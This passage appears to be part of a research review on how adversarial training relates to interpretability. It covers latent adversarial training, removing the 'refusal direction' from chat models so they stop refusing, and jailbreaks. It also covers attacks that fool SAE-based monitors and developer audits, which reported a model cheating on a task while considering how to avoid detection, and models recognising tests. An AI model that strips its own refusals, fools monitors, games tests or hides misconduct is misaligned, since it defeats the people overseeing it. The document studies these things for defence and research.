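This method differs from ordinary adversarial training only in that $\delta_i$ changes the activations instead of the input. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argued that hidden layers represent more abstract concepts, so an attack there can trigger failures for which nobody has found a prompt. In Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat, they perturbed the residual stream (the running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to) at layer 4 of 32. They chose the layer by trial and error and found that the results depended heavily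 on it. They didn't test the model against jailbreaks.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did. Casper and colleagues' attacker only tries to make the desired answer less likely. In the targeted version, the attacker minimises the loss on a specific harmful answer $\tilde y_i$:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, \tilde y_i\big)$$

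The training perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own $L_2$ budget, and only at prompt positions. On Llama-3-8B, attacks that write the start of the model's answer succeeded 49% of the time before training. Ordinary refusal training reduced this to 14%, and adding embedding and latent attacks reduced it to 7%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

### The refusal direction

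Most work on the internals of these models builds on a result about ordinary chat models. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Call the resulting direction $\hat r$, scaled to length 1. To remove it from an activation vector $a$, they computed

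$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

When researchers removed the direction associated with refusal from chat models' activations at every layer and token position, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones.

Estimates of the refusal direction can be quite stable. *AnchorRep* (2026) extracted it from Llama-3-8B with different numbers of prompts and differently worded refusals, and every version had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the original.

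Jailbreaks seem to work largely by weakening this signal. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that four quite different attacks all moved activations in a direction roughly opposite to $\hat r$. Restoring the component along $\hat r$ to its usual value for harmful prompts stopped nearly all the attacks. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) found, in 30 pairs of prompts for Llama-2-7B-chat, that jailbreaks succeeded more often when they rerouted more of the computation, which suggests that they do more than suppress safety features. Both results could be true if the rerouting ends in a weaker refusal signal.

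### How latent adversarial training changes refusal

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that LAT concentrates refusal in fewer directions. They had expected it to spread refusal over many, since a model that depends on one direction is easy to attack.

They compared the original Llama-2-7B-chat with two versions trained using Casper and colleagues' code, one with attacks on the embeddings and one with attacks on layer 4. They paired 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones and took the difference in activations for each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in these differences. They also removed the refusal direction, estimated at layer 14, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused.

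| | Original | Embedding attacks | Latent attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance, first component | 49.4% | 43.8% | about 54% |
| Share of variance, second component | 4.8% | 4.8% | about 20% |
| Refusals after removing the model's own direction | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |
| Refusals after removing the original model's direction | 20.4% | 24.0% | 25.8% |
| Refusals after removing the LAT model's direction | 10.8% | 13.7% | 16.9% |

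The first two components account for about 74% of the variance in the LAT model and 54% in the original. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT concentrates refusal, so that a single vector captures it better. But the first component's share rose by only about five points, and the second component accounts for most of the increase. The LAT model's differences are therefore closer to two-dimensional than the original's, but not necessarily closer to one-dimensional.

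It is also unclear what the second component represents. One harmful prompt asks for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, while one harmless prompt asks for three tips for staying healthy. These prompts differ in topic and wording as well as harmfulness. Removing only the second component and counting refusals would show whether it contributes to them.

#### A better estimate of the direction

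Abbas and colleagues also conclude that LAT makes the model more vulnerable to removal of its own direction. The LAT model is clearly more vulnerable than the model trained on embedding attacks, but only 3.5 points more vulnerable than the original. The 95% confidence intervals for that second comparison overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

The table also supports a more favourable reading, in which the LAT model's activations provide a more effective direction to remove, but the model itself doesn't seem easier to disable. When the same direction is removed from all three models, the LAT model refuses most often, whether the direction comes from the original model or the LAT model. Removing the LAT model's direction cuts the original model's refusals to 10.8%, about half the rate left by removing the original's own direction.

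This is the most interesting result for interpretability because it suggests researchers could use a robust model to study the standard model it came from. The difference between two averages probably mixes refusal with irrelevant differences between the prompts, and LAT may strengthen the refusal part. However, a direction that garbles a model's answers would also reduce refusals, so a repeat of the experiment should report how many answers are coherent and comply with the request.

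The experiment covers one model family, with one training run per method. The original model had no further training, so some of the differences could come from the extra data instead of the attacks. Casper and colleagues used random perturbations of the same size as a control, which would also work here.

Yu and colleagues provide a partial check on a different model. With the refusal direction removed, the original Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 53.3% of harmful requests, Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT version to 45.0%, and a version trained with embedding attacks to 36.5%. Training with embedding attacks again gave more protection than LAT, but here LAT did better than the original. On Gemma-7B, the version trained with embedding attacks did worse than one with ordinary refusal training (64.4% against 44.2%), so there is no simple rule for which method protects this direction best.

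### Training without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues then designed ReFAT, a method that removes the refusal direction during training. They recomputed the direction every four training steps, removed it from the activations on some harmful requests, and trained the model to refuse anyway. ReFAT doesn't require a gradient search, so it takes about a tenth as much computation as embedding or latent attacks.

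When Yu and colleagues removed the direction from the trained Llama-3-8B, it gave harmful answers to 10.4% of requests, compared with 7.6% when the direction was left in place. The model must therefore have another way to recognise harmful requests, but they didn't investigate what it is.

This robustness probably makes refusal harder to interpret. Subtracting the two averages still gives a direction, because two averages almost always differ. But removing that direction weakens refusal in the original model and hardly affects it in the ReFAT model, so researchers have to look for the ReFAT model's refusal mechanism elsewhere.

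### Why is refusal so concentrated?

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers a simple explanation: most refusals in training data begin with the same few words, so the first token of the answer pushes the activations for very different harmful requests in nearly the same direction.

Labunets measured concentration with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It is 1 if every row points along the same line, and higher if the rows spread over several directions. For a matrix that records only the first token of each refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with "I" and 4 if refusals are split evenly among four first tokens.

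To test the idea, Labunets trained versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The refusals began with between 1 and 16 different openings, depending on the version. Labunets compared the versions at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Versions trained on more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and removing the refusal direction had less effect on them.

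The results from Abbas and colleagues fit this pattern. If their percentages are shares of the squared singular values, the stable rank is 1 divided by the first component's share. That gives about 2.3 for the model trained against embedding attacks, 2.0 for the original model and 1.9 for the LAT model. The models' refusal rates after each has its own direction removed follow the same order, but three models are too few to establish a relationship.

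Labunets's result also means that experiments on adversarial training have to control for the wording of refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues, for example, used "Sorry, I can't do that" as the safe answer to every harmful request. If such training made refusal more concentrated, the repeated sentence might be responsible.

### Where do defences act?

A defence that changes only the end of the network seems to act too late. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, froze a language model's weights and trained only a small correction to its activations, limited to a few directions. Correcting the last token at the last layer gave little protection against attacks that add tokens to the end of the input. Correcting several of the final tokens at an early or middle layer worked much better. This is partly because attention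 carries the attacker's changes from one token to another, so they can still spread through other positions when only one is corrected.

They also used ideas from circuit analysis to make training more efficient. They scored each MLP neuron by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss, dropped the lowest-scoring 25%, and generated attacks on the smaller network. These attacks still worked on the full model. Most of the important neurons were in early and middle layers. Together, the two changes reduced the computation per training step by 29.6% but made the models moderately less robust. The models were text classifiers, however, and identifying neurons that are useful for generating attacks doesn't explain how the classifier works.

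Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, also intervened in middle layers, but without training the chat model. They compared SAE features on the words of a harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it, then shifted the features that changed most consistently. On Llama-3.1-8B, their method was about as safe as LAT and preserved more of the model's general ability. On the other three models, LAT was safer.

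Switching off parts of a network is a cruder method. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) identified circuits that produce compliant answers to jailbreaks. Removing them while the model chose its first token reduced successful attacks by up to 80%, but removing them for the whole answer produced nonsense. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), bypassing the layers that looked most affected stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, but that count included answers that were only disrupted. Blocking an attack is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the mechanism behind it.

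### Is a concentrated representation easier to interpret?

A single refusal direction is easy to find, track and test, but it may leave out most of what a researcher wants to know. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing information and of tasks the model can't do. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were clearly different. Yet adding any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it phrased the refusal.

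SAEs showed more detail, with a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to one kind. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Joad and colleagues built their test set so that the unaltered model refused only half of the requests it should refuse, so most of these refusals seem to have survived. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) likewise reports cones of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025, summarised in *Minionese*, 2026) found separate directions for recognising harm and refusing, which means a model can do the first without the second, and a direction that controls refusal doesn't explain why the model refuses.

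Whether a representation counts as concentrated also depends on how one describes it. Assogba and colleagues often needed tens to hundreds of SAE features to block jailbreaks effectively. But an SAE's decoder is linear apart from a constant, so shifting a fixed set of 200 features by fixed amounts is the same as adding one vector to the activations. The list of features is more informative than the vector only if people can understand the individual features.

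It is harder to tell which components matter when many contribute about equally. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026, *Beyond Shallow Alignment*) used three methods, none of them adversarial, to train three models to refuse harmful requests. One method, ORPO, trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In Gemma-2-9B, it spread refusal fairly evenly over the components they tested, and the ranking of components by importance was unstable when they resampled the prompts, with a correlation of 0.39 between rankings. In a version trained on written reasoning about safety, the components of the refusal circuit contributed more unevenly, and the correlation was 0.93.

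Jailbreaks also succeeded less often against the ORPO model, at 3.4% compared with 38.6% for the reasoning version. But the ORPO model refused 31.6% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, while the reasoning version refused 0.8%, and steering a single attention head didn't fix this. ORPO used a different set of prompts from the other methods, so the training method may not explain all of these differences. Still, the example shows how the properties that make a safeguard hard to remove can also make it hard to understand and correct.

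### Refusal and the rest of the network

The measurements described here from inside adversarially trained chat models all concern refusal. Refusal could become easier to interpret while the rest of the model stays the same or becomes harder to interpret. Elimadi's GPT-2 models come closer to a test of the whole network, but they are not chat models and their training did not involve refusals.

Work on ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people rate highly, suggests that results from one method or model won't carry over to others. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six such methods to three small models and tested how well a linear classifier could tell preferred from rejected answers using the models' activations. KTO and GRPO made this easier, DPO and ORPO made it harder in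 Llama and Qwen models, and PPO and SimPO changed little.

ORPO cut the Llama model's score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so its activations may be less readable only because training damaged the model. DPO is a better example, because the preference signal became harder to read while the scores held up. The SAE results from the same study are less reliable because Sinha and colleagues trained each SAE on only 200,000 tokens. Ghosh and colleagues found that most SAE features were still far from stable after 5 million.

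None of these studies compared SAE features in a chat model before and after adversarial training. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their LAT models, so researchers could train SAEs on one and on a control model trained on the same data without attacks. They should compare the features on ordinary conversations as well as harmful requests. If the features differ only on harmful requests, LAT has changed a safeguard and left most of the network as hard to interpret as before.

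## Are more interpretable networks harder to attack?

Most research on this topic makes a network robust first and then checks whether it has become easier to understand. The reverse experiment is to make a network more interpretable and then attack it. The more interpretable network should often be harder to attack if robustness and interpretability share a cause, but not if interpretability is only a side effect of adversarial training. A link could also appear because some techniques for making networks interpretable turn out to be adversarial training in another form.

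Researchers have run this experiment many times on input gradients but hardly ever on features. Their work on features has mostly tested other kinds of robustness.

### Penalising the gradient

The first attempts predate most of the work on robust models' gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, suggested that noisy gradients might be a symptom of the same problem that makes networks easy to fool. They revived a training method from 1992 that adds the squared length of the input gradient to the loss:

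$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2$$

A small change of length $\varepsilon$ to the input raises the loss by at most about $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's length. If the gradient's length is 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the loss rises by at most about 1, and halving the gradient halves that limit. This estimate is reliable only if the gradient stays roughly the same over the whole distance the attacker can move the input.

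On three datasets of digits and letters, the penalised networks resisted single-step attacks made for other networks. When the perturbations were large, they generally did better than networks trained adversarially against single-step attacks. But they seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, which use the target network's own gradients. White-box attacks are the more important test, and multi-step attacks such as PGD are even harder to resist.

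The penalised networks had smoother-looking gradients, and attacking these networks produced more sensible images. Ross and Doshi-Velez showed 11 people images of digits that an attack had altered until a network gave a chosen wrong answer. On MNIST, they judged the chosen answer the most plausible for 16.4% of the images made for a penalised network, compared with 2.0% for a standard one. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. The study was small and didn't include an adversarially trained network.

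Gradient penalties have since become much more effective. According to *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), penalizing the gradient at ordinary ImageNet photographs gives over 90% of the robustness of the best adversarial training, with 63% of the computation. This works only if the network's activation functions are smooth, probably because a ReLU network's gradient is constant within small regions and jumps between them. A small gradient at the photograph therefore gives little information about the gradient nearby.

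None of this shows that interpretability causes robustness. The penalty directly reduces the network's sensitivity to small changes, and clearer gradients could be a by-product, as they are in adversarial training.

### Training for readable gradients

To separate the two effects, one has to change what the gradient looks like without relying on its size. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, came closest to this. For each training image $x$, they prepared a target map $I(x)$ showing which pixels should matter, and trained with the loss

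$$L(\theta,x,y) - \lambda_d \cos\big(\nabla_x f_y(x),\, I(x)\big) + \lambda_m \|\nabla_x f_y(x)\|_2$$

where $f_y$ is the score of the correct class. The second term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the map, and the third keeps the gradient small. They made the maps by averaging a trained network's gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image and removing the weaker values.

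In one control, they took maps from a standard network instead of a robust one, and in another, they scrambled the pixels of the robust network's maps. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 40-step PGD with $L_\infty$ budgets.

| Training | Clean images | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 95.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on the gradients of all class scores | 85.4% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
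| Match scrambled maps | 85.7% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
| Match a standard network's maps | 84.4% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Match a robust network's maps | 85.7% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial training ($L_2$ budget 80/255) | 90.3% | 59.4% | 25.4% |

Matching the robust network's maps gave 17 points more accuracy at the smaller budget than matching scrambled ones, so the direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. On MNIST, the researchers scrambled between 10% and 100% of the pixels. The more they scrambled, the less robust the network became, even though its gradients also became smaller, which by itself should have made it more robust.

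However, maps from a standard network gave no more protection than scrambled ones, even though averaging had made some of them recognisable, showing a bird's head and neck for example. They may not have been clear enough. Alternatively, the robust network's maps may help because they show which pixels a robust network relies on, whether or not a person can read them. Noack and colleagues argue against this second explanation because averaging the robust network's gradients, which makes them clearer, usually improved the results further. But averaging may simply give a better estimate of what that network uses.

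A better test would use targets that don't come from a robust network, such as edges, which can be computed from the image itself. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports significant robustness from forcing gradients to concentrate on an image's edges, with no other penalty. However, suppressing the gradient everywhere else may also make it smaller overall, a weakness that the scrambled maps avoid. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, also trained networks directly for gradients that match human perception. They found significant robustness on several datasets, with more robustness when the match was better, and described the link as bidirectional.

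Readable gradients can't guarantee robustness, however. Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret's result about class scores means that a network could match any map in Noack and colleagues' loss without changing its predictions, so it would be just as easy to attack as before. The robustness in these experiments must therefore come from how training usually achieves the match, which seems to be by changing what the network responds to.

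### Keeping explanations stable under attack

Other methods train a network so that its explanations don't change under attack. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used class activation maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to a class's score. The values in each map add up to that score, up to a fixed scale.

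Suppose an image of a cat has a score of 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". An attack that makes the network answer "dog" has to close this gap of 3 by lowering the first score, raising the second, or both. Since each map adds up to its score, the two maps together must change by at least 3 in total. In general, if $D$ is the average change in the maps for the true class $y$ and the wrong class $y'$, measured in the $L_1$ norm, any successful attack on image $x$ has

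$$D \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

A network whose maps can't change this much can't be fooled. Boopathy and colleagues therefore trained against the largest change in the maps that an attacker could cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \gamma \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D(x, x+\delta)\Big]$$

The defender doesn't know which wrong class an attacker will choose, so in training $D$ covers all the wrong classes, weighted by the probability the network assigns to each. The table shows accuracy under 200-step PGD. The training budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

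| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 76.5% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 72.0% | 17.0% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| Stable maps, true class only | 68.5% | 6.5% | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| Stable maps, all classes | 73.5% | 27.0% | 79.0% | 14.0% |

Training for stable maps for all classes beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline. Noack and colleagues' Wide ResNet, trained with an $L_2$ budget of 320/255, kept 38.4% accuracy against an $L_\infty$ attack of the same size as in this test. Their standard network also reached 95.0% accuracy on clean images. Boopathy and colleagues' standard network reached 76.5%, so their networks were probably undertrained. They also tested only 200 images, so their CIFAR-10 results have a margin of error of about six points.

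A more basic reason not to count this as evidence that interpretability brings robustness is that the method works like adversarial training. It searches for the worst perturbation within a budget and penalises its effect. The penalised quantity also limits how far the class scores can move. When training stabilises only the true class's map, the explanation people would normally look at, the penalty is no longer tied to the gap between scores and most of the robustness disappears. So the protection comes from holding the scores steady, and the method doesn't require the maps to make sense to anyone.

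### Monosemantic features and other kinds of robustness

Research on features is closer to mechanistic interpretability than research on gradients is. The main positive result comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, who compared ordinary image features with more monosemantic ones. Some of the monosemantic features came from a sparse autoencoder trained on a finished network. Others came from a network trained from the start with features that can't be negative, which makes each feature respond mostly to one class.

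They then trained a linear classifier on each set of features, with random wrong labels on some of the images. These are the results on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Features | No wrong labels | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 56.4% | 34.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 59.7% | 45.9% |
| Non-negative training | 66.7% | 62.3% | 48.1% |

Monosemantic features also helped when the researchers added random noise to the test images or replaced photographs with sketches and stylised pictures. When they fine-tuned the whole network on 10% of the labelled images, keeping the features non-negative raised accuracy by 3.9 points.

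None of these tests involves an attacker. Wrong labels and small training sets test whether a classifier memorises errors or chance patterns in its training data, while noise and sketches test it on unfamiliar inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues found that resistance to random noise gives little protection against an attacker. Zhang and colleagues' results are good evidence that monosemantic features can be useful for more than interpretation, but they do not show whether such features make a network harder to attack.

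It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from monosemanticity. Both methods make the features sparser, which may limit memorisation by itself. With few training images, the non-negative networks had lower accuracy on the training set and higher accuracy on new images, which is the usual effect of a good regulariser. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat with sparse updates to its weights. After training on movie reviews, the sparse version's score for harmful answers was 3.53, compared with 7.90 for ordinary fine-tuning (lower is better). After training on general instructions, the scores were almost the same, at 6.04 and 6.12. Zhang and colleagues measured how many of the activations in these updates were zero, but not whether they were monosemantic.

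Their theoretical argument doesn't settle the matter. In their smallest toy model, inputs are labeled by whether $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$. The monosemantic representation is $x_1$ alone, and the polysemantic one is $x_1 - x_2$. They measure how well each separates the two classes by dividing the distance between the class averages by the product of the two standard deviations, and they prove that $x_1$ scores at least as well when at least 25% of the labels are wrong. But this score depends on the units, so halving $x_1 - x_2$ doubles its score without making the classes any easier to separate. Also, $x_1 - x_2$ is positive exactly when $x_1$ is larger, so a classifier can recover every correct label from its sign, which is impossible with $x_1$ alone.

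#### Fine-tuning in terms of features

A more recent method builds interpretable features into training. The image–caption model CLIP can classify photographs without further training. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet improves its accuracy there but often makes it worse on unusual versions of the same classes. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), Morelli, Uselis and colleagues first train an SAE on the original model. During fine-tuning, they penalise changes that the SAE's dictionary can't express and features that were inactive on the same image before fine-tuning. The model can then adapt mainly by changing the strength of features it already uses. For example, it corrected its answer for a pirate ship by strengthening a "pirate ship" feature and weakening a "schooner" one.

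The fine-tuned model averaged 64.6% on four shifted versions of ImageNet, compared with 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. But a plain $L_2$ penalty on changes to the model's final representation, which ignores features, reached 64.5%. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from keeping the representation close to the original. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the gain over the simpler penalty is marginal. The method did better on photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations (38.1 against 34.7), although its results varied more between training runs. They tested only shifted data, not adversarial attacks.

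### Can a simpler network be more fragile?

There are reasons to expect a network that relies on few features to be easier to attack, even though it sounds easier to understand. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) develops a hypothesis from *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) that classifiers are fragile because of how much of the input they discard.

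Gao and colleagues' basic example has $d$ random points in $d$ dimensions, each with its own label. If $d$ is 10,000, the points are about 141 apart, so a classifier that chooses the nearest point can withstand any change shorter than about 71. A linear network could instead output 1 for a point's own label and 0 for all the others. Its weights for that label must then be at right angles to the other 9,999 points, which leaves only one direction for them. Each point has a length of about 100, but typically only about 1 unit of it lies along this direction. An attacker can therefore change the answer by moving the input a few units, however large $d$ is. Gao and colleagues prove that a network's resistance can be as little as $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the best possible, and they extend the analysis to deeper and nonlinear networks.

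This account differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues, who trace fragility to non-robust features in the data. On this account, the features are robust when the network uses all of them together, and the network is fragile because it uses only a small part of the available evidence. If so, removing "non-robust" features from the data could discard information that a robust classifier needs.

It also seems to contradict the model from Tsipras and colleagues, in which the robust learner drops 900 weak features and keeps one strong one. The difference is partly due to the norm. An $L_\infty$ attacker can change every weak feature by the full amount at once, so having more of them gives no protection, but an $L_2$ attacker has to spread a limited change across them. Each weak feature has a mean of 0.1, so cancelling all the means takes a change of length $0.1 \times \sqrt{900} = 3$, while cancelling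 the strong feature takes only 1. The weak features together are therefore safer against an $L_2$ attacker. Whether dropping features makes a network more robust depends on the attack as well as the features.

Gao and colleagues' example is very different from ordinary image classification, where many images share each label. Their "features" are directions in the input that a person may not be able to understand, so a network that uses few of them isn't necessarily interpretable. Still, the result is evidence against a simple rule that fewer features mean more robustness.

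Compression inside the network can have a similar effect. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) showed that networks with few active neurons, or with weights concentrated in a few directions, can develop a small number of highly sensitive directions. For example, a layer that scales 100 directions by 1 has the same total squared weight as a layer that scales one direction by 10 and ignores the rest. The second layer is much simpler to describe, but an attacker who finds its one direction gets ten times the effect. Barsbey and colleagues found that these vulnerabilities persist under adversarial training.

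### Fragile descriptions

An attacker may be able to change even a human-readable description of a network's features. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that tiny changes to a language model's input can alter its sparse autoencoder (SAE) readings in most of the settings they tested, without notably changing the model's own activations.

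This weakness is in the SAE, so making the language model more robust might not remove it. The result fits Boopathy and colleagues' inequality, which holds in only one direction. For maps that add up to the class scores, a successful attack on the answer must change the explanation, but an attack can change the explanation without changing the answer. Anyone who uses SAE features to monitor a model therefore has to test the monitor against attacks separately.

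### Common cause, one-way effect or coincidence?

A common cause best explains the link between robustness and readable input gradients. Robust networks have more readable gradients, and training for readable gradients also makes networks more robust, by more than smaller gradients can explain. Based on Srinivas and colleagues' account, the common cause may be that the network ignores changes no natural image would contain, which gives an attacker less to exploit and makes the gradients follow the visible object. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the clearest controlled experiment used target maps from a robust network.

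Methods that keep explanations stable under attack work because they search for the worst perturbation and limit how far the class scores can move. The robustness they add therefore seems to come from these techniques rather than from interpretability itself.

Evidence about the internals of networks supports at most a one-way effect, in which adversarial training sometimes changes features or circuits in ways that help researchers interpret them. Experiments that vary superposition in toy models suggest that interpretability and robustness have a common cause. In larger networks, however, studies of monosemantic features have tested how networks handle noise, small datasets and unfamiliar images, but not attacks.

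A good way to start filling this gap would be to attack Zhang and colleagues' networks with PGD. Their ordinary and non-negative versions have almost the same accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images, 66.8% and 66.7%, so clean accuracy couldn't explain a difference under attack. The non-negative network is a better choice than the SAE version because keeping only the largest SAE entries can block gradients and make an attack look weaker than it is. If the non-negative network did no better than the ordinary one, it would be hard to argue that monosemantic features and adversarial robustness have a common cause.

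## Do robustness and interpretability compete in the training of frontier models?

Companies that build the most capable language models want them to resist attacks and want to inspect their internals for signs of dangerous behaviour. Pursuing one goal can help or hinder the other only if the robustness comes from training the model itself. Much of a frontier model's protection comes from safeguards around it, which do not change its weights.

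### How developers protect their models

The clearest example is Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic announced in June 2026. According to their *System Card* (2026), the two models have the same weights. Fable 5, the public version, also has classifiers that detect requests about topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When the cybersecurity classifiers trigger, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 lacks these safeguards, and only a few trusted partners can use it. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November for the next versions, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

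Fable 5 is therefore much harder to misuse than Mythos 5, but no easier or harder to interpret. The two compute the same thing at every layer, so an SAE trained on one would work equally well on the other. The drawback of this kind of robustness is that classifiers also block harmless requests. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September, that it chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks for now, while it works on reducing false positives.

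The models also have to resist some attacks themselves, especially when they work as agents that read web pages and files. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material. Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan. Anthropic also tested resistance in coding, computer use and web browsing to adaptive attackers, who adjust their attacks to the defence.

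Anthropic pays workers to help improve its models through adversarial testing, among other tasks, so attacks written by people probably influence the training. This process is much looser than adversarial training with an algorithm such as PGD. We also can't tell from a good benchmark score how a model came to resist the attacks.

Resistance to one kind of attack also doesn't imply resistance to another. Opus 5.5 did at least as well as its predecessor on every prompt injection test Anthropic reported. But when tested as an agent without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anyone studying how robustness affects a frontier model's internals therefore has to specify which kind of robustness they mean.

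### How developers look inside their models

Anthropic uses interpretability in its safety audits. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic applied to the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The SAE's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion", and the researchers used gradients to estimate which features influenced the model's behaviour. *Section 4b* of the summary describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and monitored features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).

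Another method, the natural language autoencoder, describes activations in words. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, Anthropic used these descriptions to discover that the model was internally considering how to avoid detection. The method also helped researchers find the training data that had made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

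Many recent audits look for signs that a model recognises when it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes one such audit of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

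Researchers can sometimes test that directly by suppressing a concept in the activations. When Anthropic suppressed Mythos 5's representation of how its work would be graded, the model communicated differently in coding tasks.

All of these audits require researchers to find a concept in the activations and tell it apart from others. Adversarial training would help if it made concepts overlap less, but it would make this harder if it spread a concept over many directions or gave the model a second way to represent it. The studies of refusal found some helpful effects and some harmful ones.

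OpenAI is also bringing in outsiders. In November 2026 it announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of them mainly study behaviour and safeguards:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert human control, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
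- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

The fourth is Goodfire, an interpretability company. According to OpenAI, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's task is to analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

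### Why the goals might reinforce each other

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis of Goodfire argue that if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples, there is a "profound alignment" between the aims of robustness and interpretability research, because reducing the overlap between features would serve both.

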